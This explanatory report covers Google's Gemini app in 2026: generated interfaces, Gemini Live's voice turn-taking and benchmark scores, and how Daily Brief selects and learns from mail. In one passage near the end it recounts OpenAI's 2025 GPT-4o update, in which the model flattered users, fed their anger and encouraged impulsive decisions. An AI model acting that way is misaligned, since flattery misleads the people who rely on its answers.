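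Templates are a more promising approach, since developers can make each part accessible before a model uses it. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) proposes a system in which the model works within accessible templates and adapts them to a user's needs. *LLM-Driven Accessible Interface* (2026) found that accessibility standards were still weakly integrated into systems that generate interfaces. Google instructed the model in its prototype to describe every image in words, but the company's May announcement did not mention screen readers. Until the company publishes tests, a plain text version of each answer would be safer for people who use screen readers.

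### Errors that look convincing

Leviathan and colleagues acknowledged "occasional inaccuracies" in their system's output. The system's instructions required it to support every factual claim with search results, which should help it get names and dates right but does less to ensure that a simulation behaves correctly.

In Huang's experiment, at least 95% of the web pages generated by Qwen3-14B ran properly after repair, but only 62% passed all the tests of their content. About a third of the pages therefore ran but contained an error. Qwen3-14B is a small model, and Gemini's rate of such errors is probably much lower. Huang also cites InteractScience, an earlier benchmark in which generated science demonstrations often ran but got the science wrong.

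None of these experiments tested whether polish makes readers more likely to believe such errors. The nearest evidence concerns AI judges. *When Interfaces Speak* reports that a language model scoring generated forms could favour plausible-looking ones with broken controls, and that its scoring rules had to be revised using records of which forms had actually worked. People are probably prone to the same mistake, but how strongly it affects them is unknown.

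### Inconsistency between answers

The layout the model composes for one question may not resemble the layout it composes for the next. Huq and colleagues ran 12 of their set-ups three times each, keeping the model and prompt the same. The best and worst accessibility scores for each set-up differed by 6.6 points on average. Only half of the set-ups worked equally well every time.

Google can control part of this. Its researchers found that a short addition to the instructions gave all pages the same colours and fonts, down to the generated icons. Answers then look alike, but their controls may still differ in position and behaviour. *AlignUI* (2026) treats predictability, or getting results without unexpected outcomes, as one of three things users want from an interface, along with efficiency and room to explore. Fifty people supplied 720 preferences for a model to consult while designing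 interfaces. Other participants rated the results closer to what they wanted than interfaces the model had designed without those preferences.

Answers also vary for people with free accounts because they cannot lock the app to one model. A student who asks about the Moon twice may get a simulation from one model and three paragraphs of text from another.

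## Gemini Live inside the ordinary chat

A student can also ask about the Moon aloud using Gemini Live, which replies in speech. Users can interrupt it or show it something through the phone's camera.

### From a full screen to a small pill

Google launched Live with its Pixel 9 phone in 2024 and later added camera sharing, screen sharing and links to other apps, according to the company's blog post *Gemini Live*. The old Live filled the phone's screen with a moving waveform. Snyder found this awkward for quick questions, because users could not see or copy Gemini's replies until they ended the conversation and the transcript appeared.

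Tapping the Live icon now keeps the user in the chat. 9to5Google described a small pill containing the waveform, with video and screen-sharing buttons on its left and mute and close buttons on its right. Gemini's words appear on the screen as it speaks. The user can tap to interrupt, copy the answer, export it to Google Docs or turn it into a Gmail draft, and then carry on talking. Live can also make an image, show it at once and revise it on request. Google's product page *Gemini Live ist dem Chat beigetreten* ("Gemini Live has joined the chat") lists maps, weather cards and photos among the other things Live can display.

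The mute button turns off only the microphone, so a camera or screen that the user is sharing stays on. Putting the conversation on hold stops all three.

### What carries over between speech and typing

Users can type a question, talk through the answer and go back to typing without starting a new chat. According to Google's help page *Talk naturally with Gemini Live*, tapping "End" returns the user to text, with a transcript of both sides of the conversation, and tapping "Live" starts the conversation again. Someone planning a trip could type the addresses, which are tedious to dictate, discuss the route while packing, and then copy the final list.

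Live also keeps the chat's permissions, but not all of its abilities. As of October 2026, it could use Calendar, Flights, Spotify, YouTube and a couple of dozen other services. Google's list did not include OpenTable, Canva or Instacart, the three connections it had announced alongside the redesign. People with work or school accounts could use only Calendar, Keep and Tasks by voice. Live could use past chats and connected apps to personalise its answers, but only in English in the US.

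### Two ways to build a voice assistant

The older method chains three programs. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. The developer can use any text model and inspect the text at each step. But the delays add up, and the transcript loses the speaker's tone, so a cheerful "fine" and a hurt "fine" reach the language model as the same word. If the recogniser mishears a name, the error is passed on too.

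The newer method uses a single model that takes in and produces sound. Such a model usually divides audio into short numerical units, much as a text model divides sentences into pieces of words, and predicts the units of its reply. It can respond to pitch and pace as well as words, and it does not have to finish a written answer before speaking. Gemini Live moved to this method, which Google calls native audio, in November 2025. Android Authority (2025) reported that users could then ask it to change its speed, tone or accent.

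*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on spoken requests that required looking something up or changing a booking. The chain it tested took 8.8 seconds on average to start speaking, while the version of Gemini Live in use at the time of the redesign took just under four. The chain completed 64% of the easy tasks but only 23% of the hard ones. The researchers suspected that recognition errors built up over several steps, although the single models' completion rates also fell steeply.

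### Pauses, interruptions and delay

A typed message ends when the user presses Send, but a voice system has to detect when someone has finished speaking. Researchers call this problem turn-taking. The simplest solution is to wait for a set length of silence.

Suppose a user says "Book a table for Friday", pauses for 1.2 seconds to think, and adds "no, Saturday". The system treats 0.7 seconds of silence as the end of a turn, and the model takes another 0.4 seconds to start speaking. It starts replying about Friday 1.1 seconds into the pause, so its reply overlaps with the user's correction.

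A longer threshold fixes this but slows down everything else:

| Silence threshold | What happens in the 1.2-second pause | Wait after a finished sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | Gemini cuts in after 1.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | The user finishes the request | 1.9 seconds |

With the longer threshold, the user also waits 1.9 seconds after saying "yes" or asking the time. The longer threshold adds 16 seconds of silence over 20 turns, and a speaker who pauses for two seconds still gets cut off.

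People rarely have this difficulty because they listen to the words and intonation of a sentence as well as the silence. "Book a table for" is obviously unfinished, however long the pause. Software can use the same clues. *TurnBench* (2026) tested 14 systems on recorded conversations. The best of them, which predicts upcoming speech from the sound so far, caught 84.5% of turn endings with a typical delay of 0.37 seconds.

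Developers who build on Google's voice models can adjust how readily the system detects the start and end of speech. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists the defaults for an earlier model as low sensitivity to the start of speech and high sensitivity to the end. Those defaults make the model reply sooner rather than wait to see if the speaker continues, though the Gemini app may use different ones.

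To handle interruptions, Gemini has to keep listening while it talks, which engineers call full-duplex conversation. It should stop if the user says "wait, not that one", carry on if the user murmurs "mm-hmm", and ignore a remark to somebody else in the room. In a noisy place, users can turn off voice interruption and tap the screen to interrupt instead.

### The dictation microphone

The text box has a second microphone button, for dictation. It turns speech into a written prompt, so Gemini does not have to reply between phrases. Google said in May that it had "re-engineered the mic" so that people could talk through a complex idea without getting cut off. It did not explain the change. A longer wait causes much less trouble here than in Live. The user in the example could take three seconds to decide between Friday and Saturday without losing anything, since they are still composing the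 request.

Google replaced the speech recognition model, Chirp 3, with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe from 26 August. According to Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026), the new model removes "ums" and "ahs", recognises more than 85 languages and gets about 4% of words wrong in live speech. These errors matter more in a name or a flight number than in a request for dinner ideas.

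### The models behind Live

Live ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live when Google released the redesign. In March, Wu and Ding (2026) introduced the model in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* and said it would answer faster and follow a conversation for twice as long. Google has since replaced the model twice. Li (2026) reported the first change in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*, and McNeal (2026) reported the second in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*.

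| Model | In Gemini Live from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash native audio (probably) | November 2025 | Adjustable speed, tone and accent |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 26 March 2026 | Faster replies and longer conversations |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 15 September 2026 | Works on a task while it talks |
| Gemini 4 Live | 2 December 2026 | Starts speaking in 0.39 seconds |

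The September model can search for something or use another program in the background without falling silent. Wheatley (2026) described in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* how it opens with phrases such as "let me check that" while it works. This makes a delay easier to bear, but the user still has to wait for the answer.

Gemini 4 Live starts replying more than three times as fast as its predecessor, so the predecessor must have taken over 1.1 seconds. At the new speed, the 0.7 seconds of silence in the earlier example would make up most of the wait. Google would then gain more from better detecting when people have finished speaking than from making the model even faster.

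### Tests of turn-taking

Researchers have tested Google's voice models mostly through its developer service, where the settings may differ from those in the app. The most detailed tests also came out before the September and December models.

Full-Duplex-Bench, first published in 2025, plays speech to a system and records whether it starts to talk. The first version has 353 samples in which the user pauses, 119 in which the user finishes, 200 interruptions, and 55 in which a listener would normally say no more than "mm-hmm", according to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026). In the results listed in *TASTE2* (2026), Gemini Live wrongly started talking in 26% of the pauses in one set of recordings and 31% in another. When users had finished, it replied only 66% of the time, after about 1.3 seconds.

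Gemini Live therefore replied too early in some cases and too slowly in others, and a different silence threshold would have improved one and worsened the other. Better detection can help with both, up to a point. The system in *SoulX-Duplug* (2026) replied to 93% of finished turns in less than half Gemini's time, but it cut into slightly more pauses. These Gemini scores probably come from an older model than the one in the redesigned app.

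Gemini Live had mixed results in tests of interruption. On the same benchmark, it responded to 89% of interruptions, and its replies averaged 3.4 out of 5 for relevance. In *FLEXI* (2025), another test, it continued with its previous topic after four of the six user interruptions, but six cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

Lin and colleagues tested the model that Live used in May. They recorded 12 native and non-native English speakers making 100 requests with natural pauses, fillers and changes of mind. The last column of the table shows how long each system took to give the actual answer, not a phrase like "let me check".

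| System | Tasks completed correctly | Requests answered | Replies that began before the user had finished | Seconds to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime (OpenAI) | 60% | 96% | 13.5% | 6.9 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 78% | 19.2% | 4.3 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 92% | 14.1% | 7.3 |
| Chain of three programs | 45% | 100% | 33.0% | 10.1 |

The newer Gemini model was faster and completed more tasks than the older one, but it was worse at taking turns. Out of 100 requests, it left 22 unanswered and interrupted about 15 others, so it replied at a suitable moment about 63 times. The older model did so about 79 times. Google had promoted the new model for its speed and naturalness, but these results suggest that some of the added speed made conversation worse.

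Changes of mind, like the switch from Friday to Saturday, were particularly hard. Gemini Live 3.1 completed 35% of the requests that contained one, compared with 47% for Gemini Live 2.5 and 59% for GPT-Realtime. The gap between the two Gemini versions is only two or three recordings, but none of the systems did well.

### Tests of spoken tasks and reasoning

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania et al., 2026) tested voice systems on 278 customer service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, using a simulated customer. GPT-5, a text model, completed 85% of the tasks. The voice systems completed 31–51% with clear American speech and no interruptions, and 26–38% with varied accents, background noise and people talking over them. Google's model, Gemini Live 2.5, scored lowest in both conditions, judging by the drop the paper reports for each company. But its score fell the least when conditions got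 worse, and accents hardly affected it.

In one three-minute call, a customer who wanted to exchange a jigsaw puzzle ran into several problems with Gemini Live. Eight seconds in, Gemini interrupted the customer's first sentence with "Hello!" A minute later, it stopped talking when the customer answered a question early, but then said nothing for five seconds. When the customer told someone else "Give me a moment", Gemini replied, "Sure, take your time." The researchers count this as an error, though many callers would find it polite. Gemini correctly kept talking when the customer murmured "mm-hmm".

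Mishearing explains only part of the accuracy gap between text and voice models. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) measures the gap by rewriting written problems for speech, keeping the difficulty the same, and subtracting a voice system's accuracy from that of a strong text model. It suggests two causes. A text model can revise its reasoning before it answers, while a voice model that has started talking cannot take back what it has said. The voice model also has to produce fluent speech while solving the problem.

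Gemini 3.1 Flash Live answers spoken reasoning questions much more accurately when set to think longer, but it responds more slowly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reports that at the lowest thinking level, the model got 70.5% right on Big Bench Audio, a set of such questions, and took 0.96 seconds to respond. At the highest level, it got 95.9% right and took 2.98 seconds. That delay is acceptable before a logic puzzle but would be tiresome in small talk.

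Long, messy conversations were harder than single questions. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) describes a test of 452 conversations, each with three to eight turns of unscripted human speech. The test checks whether a system remembers earlier details, keeps following instructions, stays consistent and copes when speakers correct themselves. Wu and Ding reported that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest score, passing 36.1% of the time.

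Google's later models are much better at completing tasks. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking scored 68.6% on τ-Voice, more than double the result of the model that Ray and colleagues had tested a few months earlier, but only 35.1% on a separate set of banking tasks. Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% on a second version of τ-Voice, about 14% better than its predecessor. These scores measure whether the system completed the task, even if it interrupted the customer several times. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* says the September models know "when to talk – and when to stay silent", but gives no turn-taking scores.

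### The August 2026 upgrade

On 26 August, Google gave Live access to more of the user's information and let it do more with it. Joshi (2026), in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, described four additions:

- Users can ask "What's my daily brief?" and hear it read out, if their plan includes Daily Brief.
- They can search, summarise, star, archive or delete Gmail messages by voice.
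- They can ask questions that draw on Personal Intelligence, such as which restaurant they visited in New York last summer.
- If their plan includes Spark, the background agent, they can hand it a longer job and stop talking while it works.

Google's example combines several of these. A parent making coffee asks what the day looks like, and Gemini reads out the schedule and mentions some school newsletters. The parent then asks it to find the event invitations in their email and add them to the family calendar with driving times. Gemini passes the job to Spark.

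A parent with wet hands can listen to a schedule, but checking a list of new calendar entries by ear is slow, and a misheard date may go unnoticed until the family misses the event. According to Google's help page, users can tap Undo or ask Gemini to reverse an action while Live is open on the screen. If Live is running in the background, they have to open the other app and correct the mistake there. Hands-free users are the most likely to run Live in the background, so they have the least protection against a misheard command.

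Joshi also wrote that "63% of users talk to Gemini out loud". He did not say who counts as a user, what period the figure covers, or how often someone must speak to be included. It could include people who have dictated a single prompt, or who ask Gemini to set a timer or find a route in the car. Although the figure appears in a post about Live, it does not show that 63% of users have tried Live, let alone that they hold long conversations with it. Multiplying it by the app's 900 million monthly users could also give a wrong total, because Google may have calculated the percentage from a different group.

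### Regional dialects and accents

In May, Google promised to add regional dialects "soon" so that users could choose a voice that "truly resonates" with them. It added two new voices the same day, but Android Authority's *Gemini gets two new voices just in time for Google I/O 2026* (2026) found them only in the US.

Google partly kept its promise of dialects on 2 December, six and a half months after the announcement, with Gemini 4 Live. McNeal reported new voices in the app with local accents from the US, the UK, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil. An accent is a way of pronouncing words, while a dialect also has its own vocabulary and grammar. A Brazilian user can now hear a Brazilian voice, but a choice between the speech of Recife and Porto Alegre would be closer to what Google had described.

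### Reviewers' experience and the October designs

Snyder had considered Live mostly a novelty, useful mainly for showing Gemini a plant or a room. He came to prefer it to the ordinary chat because it gave him nearly everything the chat did without the typing. He mainly praised on-screen features: the text of the answers, the images and the copy button. His experience supports Google's decision to put Live in the chat, but it provides little evidence about whether Gemini had become better at conversation.

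The round button that Google was testing for Live in October is only a visual change. Oberoi reported that another unfinished design, found earlier that month, has a waveform and a button that mutes Gemini's voice. The current mute button mutes the user. With the new one, people could ask a question aloud and read the reply, which would be useful in an office or on a train. It would also save time, since most people read faster than Gemini talks. Google had released neither design when Oberoi wrote, and he thought it might choose something else.

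## Daily Brief: what it reads, how it is made and how it learns

Daily Brief runs without a request, unlike Gemini Live, which waits for the user to speak. Once each morning, Gemini goes through a person's mail, calendar and past chats and lists what seems to need attention. Google has documented the settings, sections and buttons fairly well, but it has said little about how Gemini decides which emails matter, so most of what can be said about that step is inferred.

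### The settings a brief needs

According to a Google help page from June 2026, users had to be at least 18, live in the US and sign in with a personal account. Work, school and supervised accounts did not qualify. Users also needed a paid plan until Google dropped that condition in September. The brief was available only in English, in the mobile app and on the web.

Users must also be eligible for Personal Intelligence, connect Google Workspace (here, Gmail, Calendar and related apps) and turn on Memory. Someone who doesn't want Gemini to use past chats therefore can't get a brief. Google lists Workspace as a single requirement and does not describe a calendar-only version.

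It is less clear whether people have to opt in to the brief itself. In May, Google said Gemini would start work "once you opt in", but the help page says the brief is "designed to work automatically if you're eligible" and explains how to turn it off. The two statements are consistent if opting in means connecting Workspace and turning on Memory. In that case, someone who did both in January to get better restaurant suggestions could have received a brief in May without choosing to.

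The first brief arrives the morning after setup, according to TechCabal's *How Google's Daily Brief works and how to set it up*. Users open it from the side panel. Google also sends a notification each morning, which users can turn off separately, as Li (2026) explained in *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*.

### What Gemini reads, and when

Google's *Daily Brief*, the feature's product page, says Gemini prepares the brief once each morning and that users cannot choose the time. The only more precise information comes from before the launch, when Android Authority's *Gemini's upcoming Daily brief feature looks a lot more polished now* (2026) found that Gemini made the brief some time after midnight in an unreleased version and printed the time at the end. The released version probably works much the same way, since the brief has to be ready when people get up.

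The product page also says that Gemini "proactively tracks your calendar and inbox" in the background, but the finished brief doesn't change during the day.

Google's descriptions of the sources don't quite agree. The help page names Gmail, Calendar and Gemini chats, and says the most urgent items "primarily" come from them. The product page's introduction says Gemini scans "your inbox, calendar, and tasks at hand", but its FAQ lists only Gmail, Calendar and chats. Google's *Gemini Drops*, a running list of new features, leaves out chats and adds Drive.

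The word "tasks" may not refer to Google Tasks, Google's to-do list app. In lower case, "tasks at hand" may simply mean things a person has to do, and the list of questions, which is the more careful text, doesn't mention the app. Thurrott's *Google Expands the Availability of Gemini Daily Brief in the U.S* repeated that Gemini scans "tasks", which a reader could easily take to mean the app.

Users can test this by entering a task in Google Tasks, due the next day, and mentioning it nowhere else. If it appears in the brief, they can open the "More" menu under the item to see where it came from. If it doesn't appear, that is weaker evidence, since Gemini may have read the task but left it out as low priority. Until Google clarifies this, people who keep their deadlines only in Google Tasks can't count on the brief to remind them.

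### How Gemini chooses and arranges the items

Google says Gemini gathers urgent updates from Gmail, upcoming events from Calendar and "relevant follow-up details", then organises them according to the user's goals. Google has not said how many messages Gemini reads, how far back it looks, how it determines the user's goals or which model writes the brief.

A system that produces this kind of list would probably go through four steps:

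1. Collect recent mail, upcoming events and relevant parts of past chats.
2. Pick out possible items, such as a question, a deadline or a change of plan, and combine those that concern the same thing.
3. Rank them by urgency, by importance to this user and by whether the user has to do anything.
4. Write a short entry for each item that remains, with a suggested next step.

Google may do all this in a single request to a model, or it may use separate programs for some steps. Faults in different steps can look the same to the user. If a deadline is missing from the brief, Gemini may have overlooked the email, misread it or ranked it too low.

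Daily Brief's "Top of mind" section contains timely items that the user can act on. "Looking ahead" covers longer-term goals, and Gemini uses Personal Intelligence to suggest next steps for them. Li also described a section between them, called "FYI", for other items with dates attached. In June, Google's help page did not mention FYI, but it referred to two "main" sections, so FYI may still have existed as a minor one.

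### An invented example

Ruth is a freelance translator with a daughter at school. Gemini prepares her brief at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday, when she has six new messages and two appointments. The week before, she asked Gemini for a study plan for an interpreting exam. The table shows where each item would probably go, based on the section descriptions.

| Message or appointment | Likely place | Reason |
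|---|---|---|
| A client needs a yes or no about a job by noon today | Top of mind | Ruth has to answer within hours |
| The school wants a form for a museum trip by Wednesday | Top of mind | It is a task with a close deadline |
| The dentist has moved Wednesday's appointment from 3:00 to 4:30 | Top of mind | Ruth's calendar is now wrong |
| The electricity company will take an automatic payment on Friday | FYI | It has a date, but Ruth has nothing to do |
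| A shoe shop's sale ends tonight | Left out | The deadline is advertising |
| A friend has sent holiday photos | Left out | The message has no date or request |
| Calendar: video call at 10:00 today | Top of mind | It happens this morning |
| Calendar: dentist on Wednesday at 3:00 | Combined with the dentist's message | Both concern the same appointment |

"Looking ahead" could use the earlier chat to suggest that Ruth set aside two hours on Thursday for a practice exam. Her brief would then have six items, four under "Top of mind" and one in each of the other sections.

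The shoe sale email is harder for software to rank than it looks because, like the client's message, it has urgent wording and a deadline today. A system that ranked mail by deadline alone would put both near the top, so Gemini also has to account for who sent the message and whether Ruth would care. If she had spent the weekend asking Gemini about running shoes, the sale might belong in the brief.

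Ruth may well care more about the friend who sent her photos than about her electricity bill, but Google built the main section around timely things to act on. A brief that follows this rule will tend to show people their obligations and leave out much of their pleasant mail.

The dentist appointment is a good test of whether Gemini adds anything to a list of unread messages. If Gemini connects the email with the calendar entry, it can warn Ruth that the time has changed and offer to correct the entry. Otherwise, the brief may list the appointment at 3:00 and mention 4:30 elsewhere.

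If the client then writes at 7:40 to say that another translator has taken the job, Ruth's brief will still list a reply due by noon, because Gemini wrote it at 3 a.m. *Gemini Daily Brief could soon be actually useful all day long* (Siddiqui, 2026) called this one of the feature's biggest annoyances, since users had no way to update a brief after a change of plan.

### What the user can do with each item

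Google says users can set reminders, open emails, draft replies and schedule events from the brief. Ruth could ask for a draft accepting the job, then correct and send it. The pre-launch screenshots also showed a button that copied an event's details from an email into the calendar. Ruth would still have to fill in the school's form herself, but she could open the message without searching for it.

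The "More" menu under each item lets users start a chat about it, mark it complete, dismiss it, rate it or see its source. If they mark an item complete by mistake, they can change it back.

The source is the most useful check on errors, because a user who doubts a deadline can compare it with the original message. But this works only for items in the brief. Google doesn't mention a list of the messages that Gemini read and left out, so users would have to look through their inbox for anything it missed, and those who use the brief to avoid their inbox are the least likely to do that.

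### What each kind of feedback changes

Google gives a short explanation for most kinds of feedback, but not how strongly each one counts or how long its effect lasts.

| What the user does | What Google says it changes | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Rates an item "Helpful" or "Not helpful" | Guides how Gemini personalises the brief | Whether the rating applies to the topic, the sender or the wording |
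| Marks an item complete | Shows progress and adjusts later recommendations | Whether Gemini also stops mentioning related messages |
| Dismisses an item | Same explanation as for marking it complete | Whether Gemini treats it as a sign of low interest |
| Chats about an item | Improves Gemini's understanding and personalises later content | Which parts of the chat Gemini uses |
| States a preference in a chat | No separate explanation for Daily Brief | Whether Gemini applies it every day |

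"Not helpful" is ambiguous. Ruth might choose it for the electricity payment because she never wants to see automatic payments, because she already knew about this one or because the entry gave the wrong amount. Daily Brief should drop such items in the first case, change nothing in the second and read more carefully in the third. A dismissal is also ambiguous, since people sometimes dismiss things they have dealt with elsewhere.

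Ruth could explain her reason in a chat. "Leave out automatic payments unless the amount is unusual" is far more specific than a thumbs down. Google saves the chat to her Gemini activity, and past chats are among the brief's sources, so her comment could affect later briefs. TechCabal also advises readers to state preferences in ordinary chats and let Memory carry them over. This is plausible, but Google does not document it as a method for the brief.

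Google promises on its product page that Gemini will "immediately adapt for your next brief", but in its May announcement it described steering the brief with ratings "over time". Both may be true, since a clear instruction could take effect the next morning, but a single thumbs down shouldn't remove a whole kind of mail from the brief.

### How a few ratings could change the list

A small calculation illustrates why, though it is not Google's method. Suppose a system estimates the value of each kind of mail as the share of its ratings that are "Helpful", and includes that kind only if its value is at least 0.35. To avoid overreacting to the first rating, the system starts each kind with four imaginary ratings, two "Helpful" and two not.

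School newsletters start at 2/4, or 0.50. When Ruth rates one "Not helpful", the value falls to 2/5, or 0.40. She does the same the following week, the value falls to 2/6, or 0.33, and the newsletters disappear from her brief.

One "Helpful" rating would raise the value to 3/7, or 0.43, and bring the newsletters back. But Ruth can't rate something she no longer sees, so the estimate stays at 0.33 even if a later newsletter announces that the school will close on Monday. A carefully designed system would occasionally include a low-ranked item to check whether her needs had changed, or let an urgent date override a low value.

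With 20 imaginary ratings at the start instead of four, half of them good, Ruth would have to reject nine newsletters before they disappeared. One hasty tap would have less effect, but if she dislikes newsletters, she would keep seeing them for much longer.

The result also depends on how the system defines a "kind" of mail. Ruth meant her two ratings to remove the newsletters. If the system groups everything from the school together, those ratings would also lower the value of the museum form, and she could miss a deadline.

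Gemini may store a note such as "Ruth does not want school newsletters" instead of scores like these, and give the note to the model each night along with her mail. *Gemini Daily Brief could soon become much more useful and customizable* (Gangwar, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It describes a tuning feature in which the app sent the text of a suggested preference to Gemini when a user tapped it. A note can express exceptions better than a number can, but the model may interpret it differently from one day to the next.

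### Adjusting one brief and training a model

Whether Gemini uses scores or notes, this kind of feedback can change Ruth's brief without changing the model. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and on the information it receives with each request. Personalisation changes that information, so two people can use the same model and get different briefs because their mail, chats and preferences differ. If Ruth's preferences cause trouble, she can correct them without changing anyone else's brief.

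Training on ratings changes the model's weights. The company collects feedback from many people and adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated well. This affects everyone who uses the model, including people who have never rated anything, and a user can't undo it by changing a setting.

OpenAI ran into trouble with this when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version was far too agreeable. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept the flattery in check.

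OpenAI said that a thumbs down usually meant something had gone wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. The results of OpenAI's routine tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

A morning digest could go wrong in a similar way. Ruth might rate a reminder about an overdue tax payment "Not helpful" because she doesn't want to think about it. If the rating affects only her own brief, she may miss the next reminder. If a company trained a model on millions of such ratings, it could learn to put unwelcome news lower in everyone's brief. The average rating would then go up while the briefs got worse.

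Nothing suggests that this has happened with Daily Brief. Google describes personalising "your" brief and "your" future updates, which means adjustment for one user. This wording doesn't settle whether Google also uses the ratings to train its models, which depends on its wider rules for Gemini data.

### Availability from May to December 2026

In May, Google offered Daily Brief only to adult subscribers in the US. Daily Brief still required a paid plan on 26 August, when Joshi announced the spoken version in Gemini Live.

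That requirement lasted about another week. Li reported that Google had dropped it on Friday, 4 September. Gangwar (2026) noted in *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users* that the release was gradual, so some people who met every condition still had to wait. The change made the brief available to many more people, but they still had to connect Workspace and turn on Memory.

Free access did not extend beyond the US. The UAE technology site tbreak reported in September that the brief was still available only in the US and in English, though Google planned to add more countries and languages. Google appears not to have added any by early December. Spark, which also began as a feature for US subscribers, has become available worldwide, according to *Gemini Drops*. That list is a poor guide to changes in Daily Brief, however, since it still did not mention free access in late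 November.

### Features found in the app's code

Android Authority regularly looks through new versions of Google's app for unfinished features and sometimes activates them. It found several that would address the problems in Ruth's example. None appears to have reached ordinary users by early December 2026.

| Feature | Found | Condition at the time | What users can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
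| Text box for tuning the brief | 24 July | Seemed to work when activated | Rate items or chat about them |
| "Customize your brief" button | Later in the summer | Had replaced the text box | The same |
| "Talk through your brief" button | 1 September | The sound worked, but the display was unfinished | Ask Gemini Live for the brief |
| "Refresh daily brief" option | 15 September | The option appeared but produced no new brief | Wait until the next morning |

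Users could type or dictate a request in the text box or choose a suggested one, such as more calendar events, updates from school or more concise wording. A button later replaced the text box and opened a menu of similar choices. Android Authority reported that users could give a topic priority, follow a topic, change the tone or type something else, but could no longer dictate a request. Either version would let Ruth tell Gemini what she wanted before it made a mistake, whereas the current ratings only let her object afterwards.

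The audio button would add little to what Live can already do. In *Google could soon make it easier to listen to your Gemini Daily Brief*, Gangwar (2026) found that the button just opened Live and started the reading. It would mainly help people who don't know they can ask Live to read the brief.

Manual refresh would make the biggest difference. Ruth could update her brief at 8 a.m. and see that the client no longer needed an answer, but she would have to know that something had changed or make a habit of refreshing the brief before acting on it. Siddiqui expected the option to draw on new mail and calendar entries, but could not get it to produce an updated brief. Google sometimes abandons features at this stage, so it may never release the ones found in the code.

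## Whether a morning digest helps: earlier attempts, rivals and reviews

Daily Brief is at least Google's fourth attempt since 2012 to tell people what they need to know before they ask. Google withdrew one earlier attempt within days, and OpenAI retired a similar product a month after Daily Brief came out. Reviewers disagree sharply about Daily Brief, mostly for understandable reasons.

### Google Now

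Google released Google Now with Android 4.1 on 9 July 2012. It displayed "cards", small panels that each held one kind of information, such as the weather, the journey time home or the progress of a parcel. It chose them using a person's searches, location and habits. That October, Google connected it to Gmail, so that a flight or hotel confirmation in the inbox produced a card. *Popular Science* named Google Now the innovation of the year. In 2015, Google let other companies' apps, including Airbnb and Lyft, add their own cards.

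Google had to design each kind of Google Now card in advance. This worked well for a boarding pass, which always has a flight number and a time, but there was no card for an email from a client who wants an answer by noon. A language model can read that email without anyone having planned for it, which is Daily Brief's main advantage over Google Now.

Google began dropping the Google Now name in 2015 and replaced the cards with a feed the following year. Some of Google Now's features survive in the Google app and its Discover tab.

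### Daily Hub

In August 2025, Google launched Daily Hub on its Pixel 10 phones to gather reminders, events and other useful information in one place. Android Authority's *One of Gemini's newest features is already ruined* (2026) reports that Daily Hub showed a single temperature with no forecast, and that its suggested topics included "Perfect belly dance finger cymbals". It also repeatedly failed to bring up emails such as tickets when the writer needed them, and it did not connect to Google Tasks, Google Keep or Fitbit.

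Google withdrew Daily Hub a few days after the phones went on sale. It called this a temporary pause, but the feature had not returned by May 2026.

After the withdrawal, another writer tried to build a replacement by giving Gemini a prompt with 15 sections, from traffic to dinner ideas. Android Authority's *I turned Gemini into a smarter Daily Hub alternative* (2025) reports that the news and traffic were very good. The personal part was less reliable, as Gemini sometimes refused to fetch the writer's calendar and suggested the same dinner several days running. On 23 September, it said there were no Premier League matches that weekend, but gave the next round's date as 27 September, which was that Saturday. Google has replaced the app's models several times since, so these errors are little evidence of Daily Brief's accuracy now. Such errors could still be a reason for a company to prefer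 a narrower digest of mail and appointments.

### CC, the experiment behind Daily Brief

On 16 December 2025, Google Labs, which runs the company's experimental products, opened a waiting list for CC. According to Google's *Help boost your daily productivity with CC* (2025), CC used Gmail, Calendar, Drive and the web to write a morning email called "Your Day Ahead", which summarised the person's schedule and tasks and included drafts and calendar links where useful. Adults in the US and Canada could apply with a personal account, and paying subscribers had priority.

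People could correct CC, add a task or tell it about themselves by replying to its email. Google Labs' *CC* explains that they could also add the assistant to an email thread and ask for a summary, which it would send only to them.

Droid Life's *Google Makes Gemini's Daily Brief a Free Feature* (2026) says that CC "graduated" into Daily Brief and that the writer's CC briefings moved into Gemini. CC's digest arrived in the email inbox, next to the messages it described, while Daily Brief sends a notification that leads to the Gemini app. Canadians could join CC, but Google has so far limited Daily Brief to the US.

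### Samsung's Now Brief

Samsung introduced Now Brief with its Galaxy S25 phones in early 2025. It has separate versions for the morning, the commute and the evening. Samsung's *How to set up and use Now brief* lists its sources, which include schedules, reminders, weather, health, travel, music and Samsung's Wallet and smart home apps. Users can open it from the lock screen, a home screen widget or a panel at the edge of the display.

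Shaik (2026), in *Samsung Now Brief went from borderline useless to something I actually use*, describes trying Now Brief for a few days and then forgetting it existed. By April 2026, Shaik was using it daily because it had begun to draw on many more sources and to feel personal.

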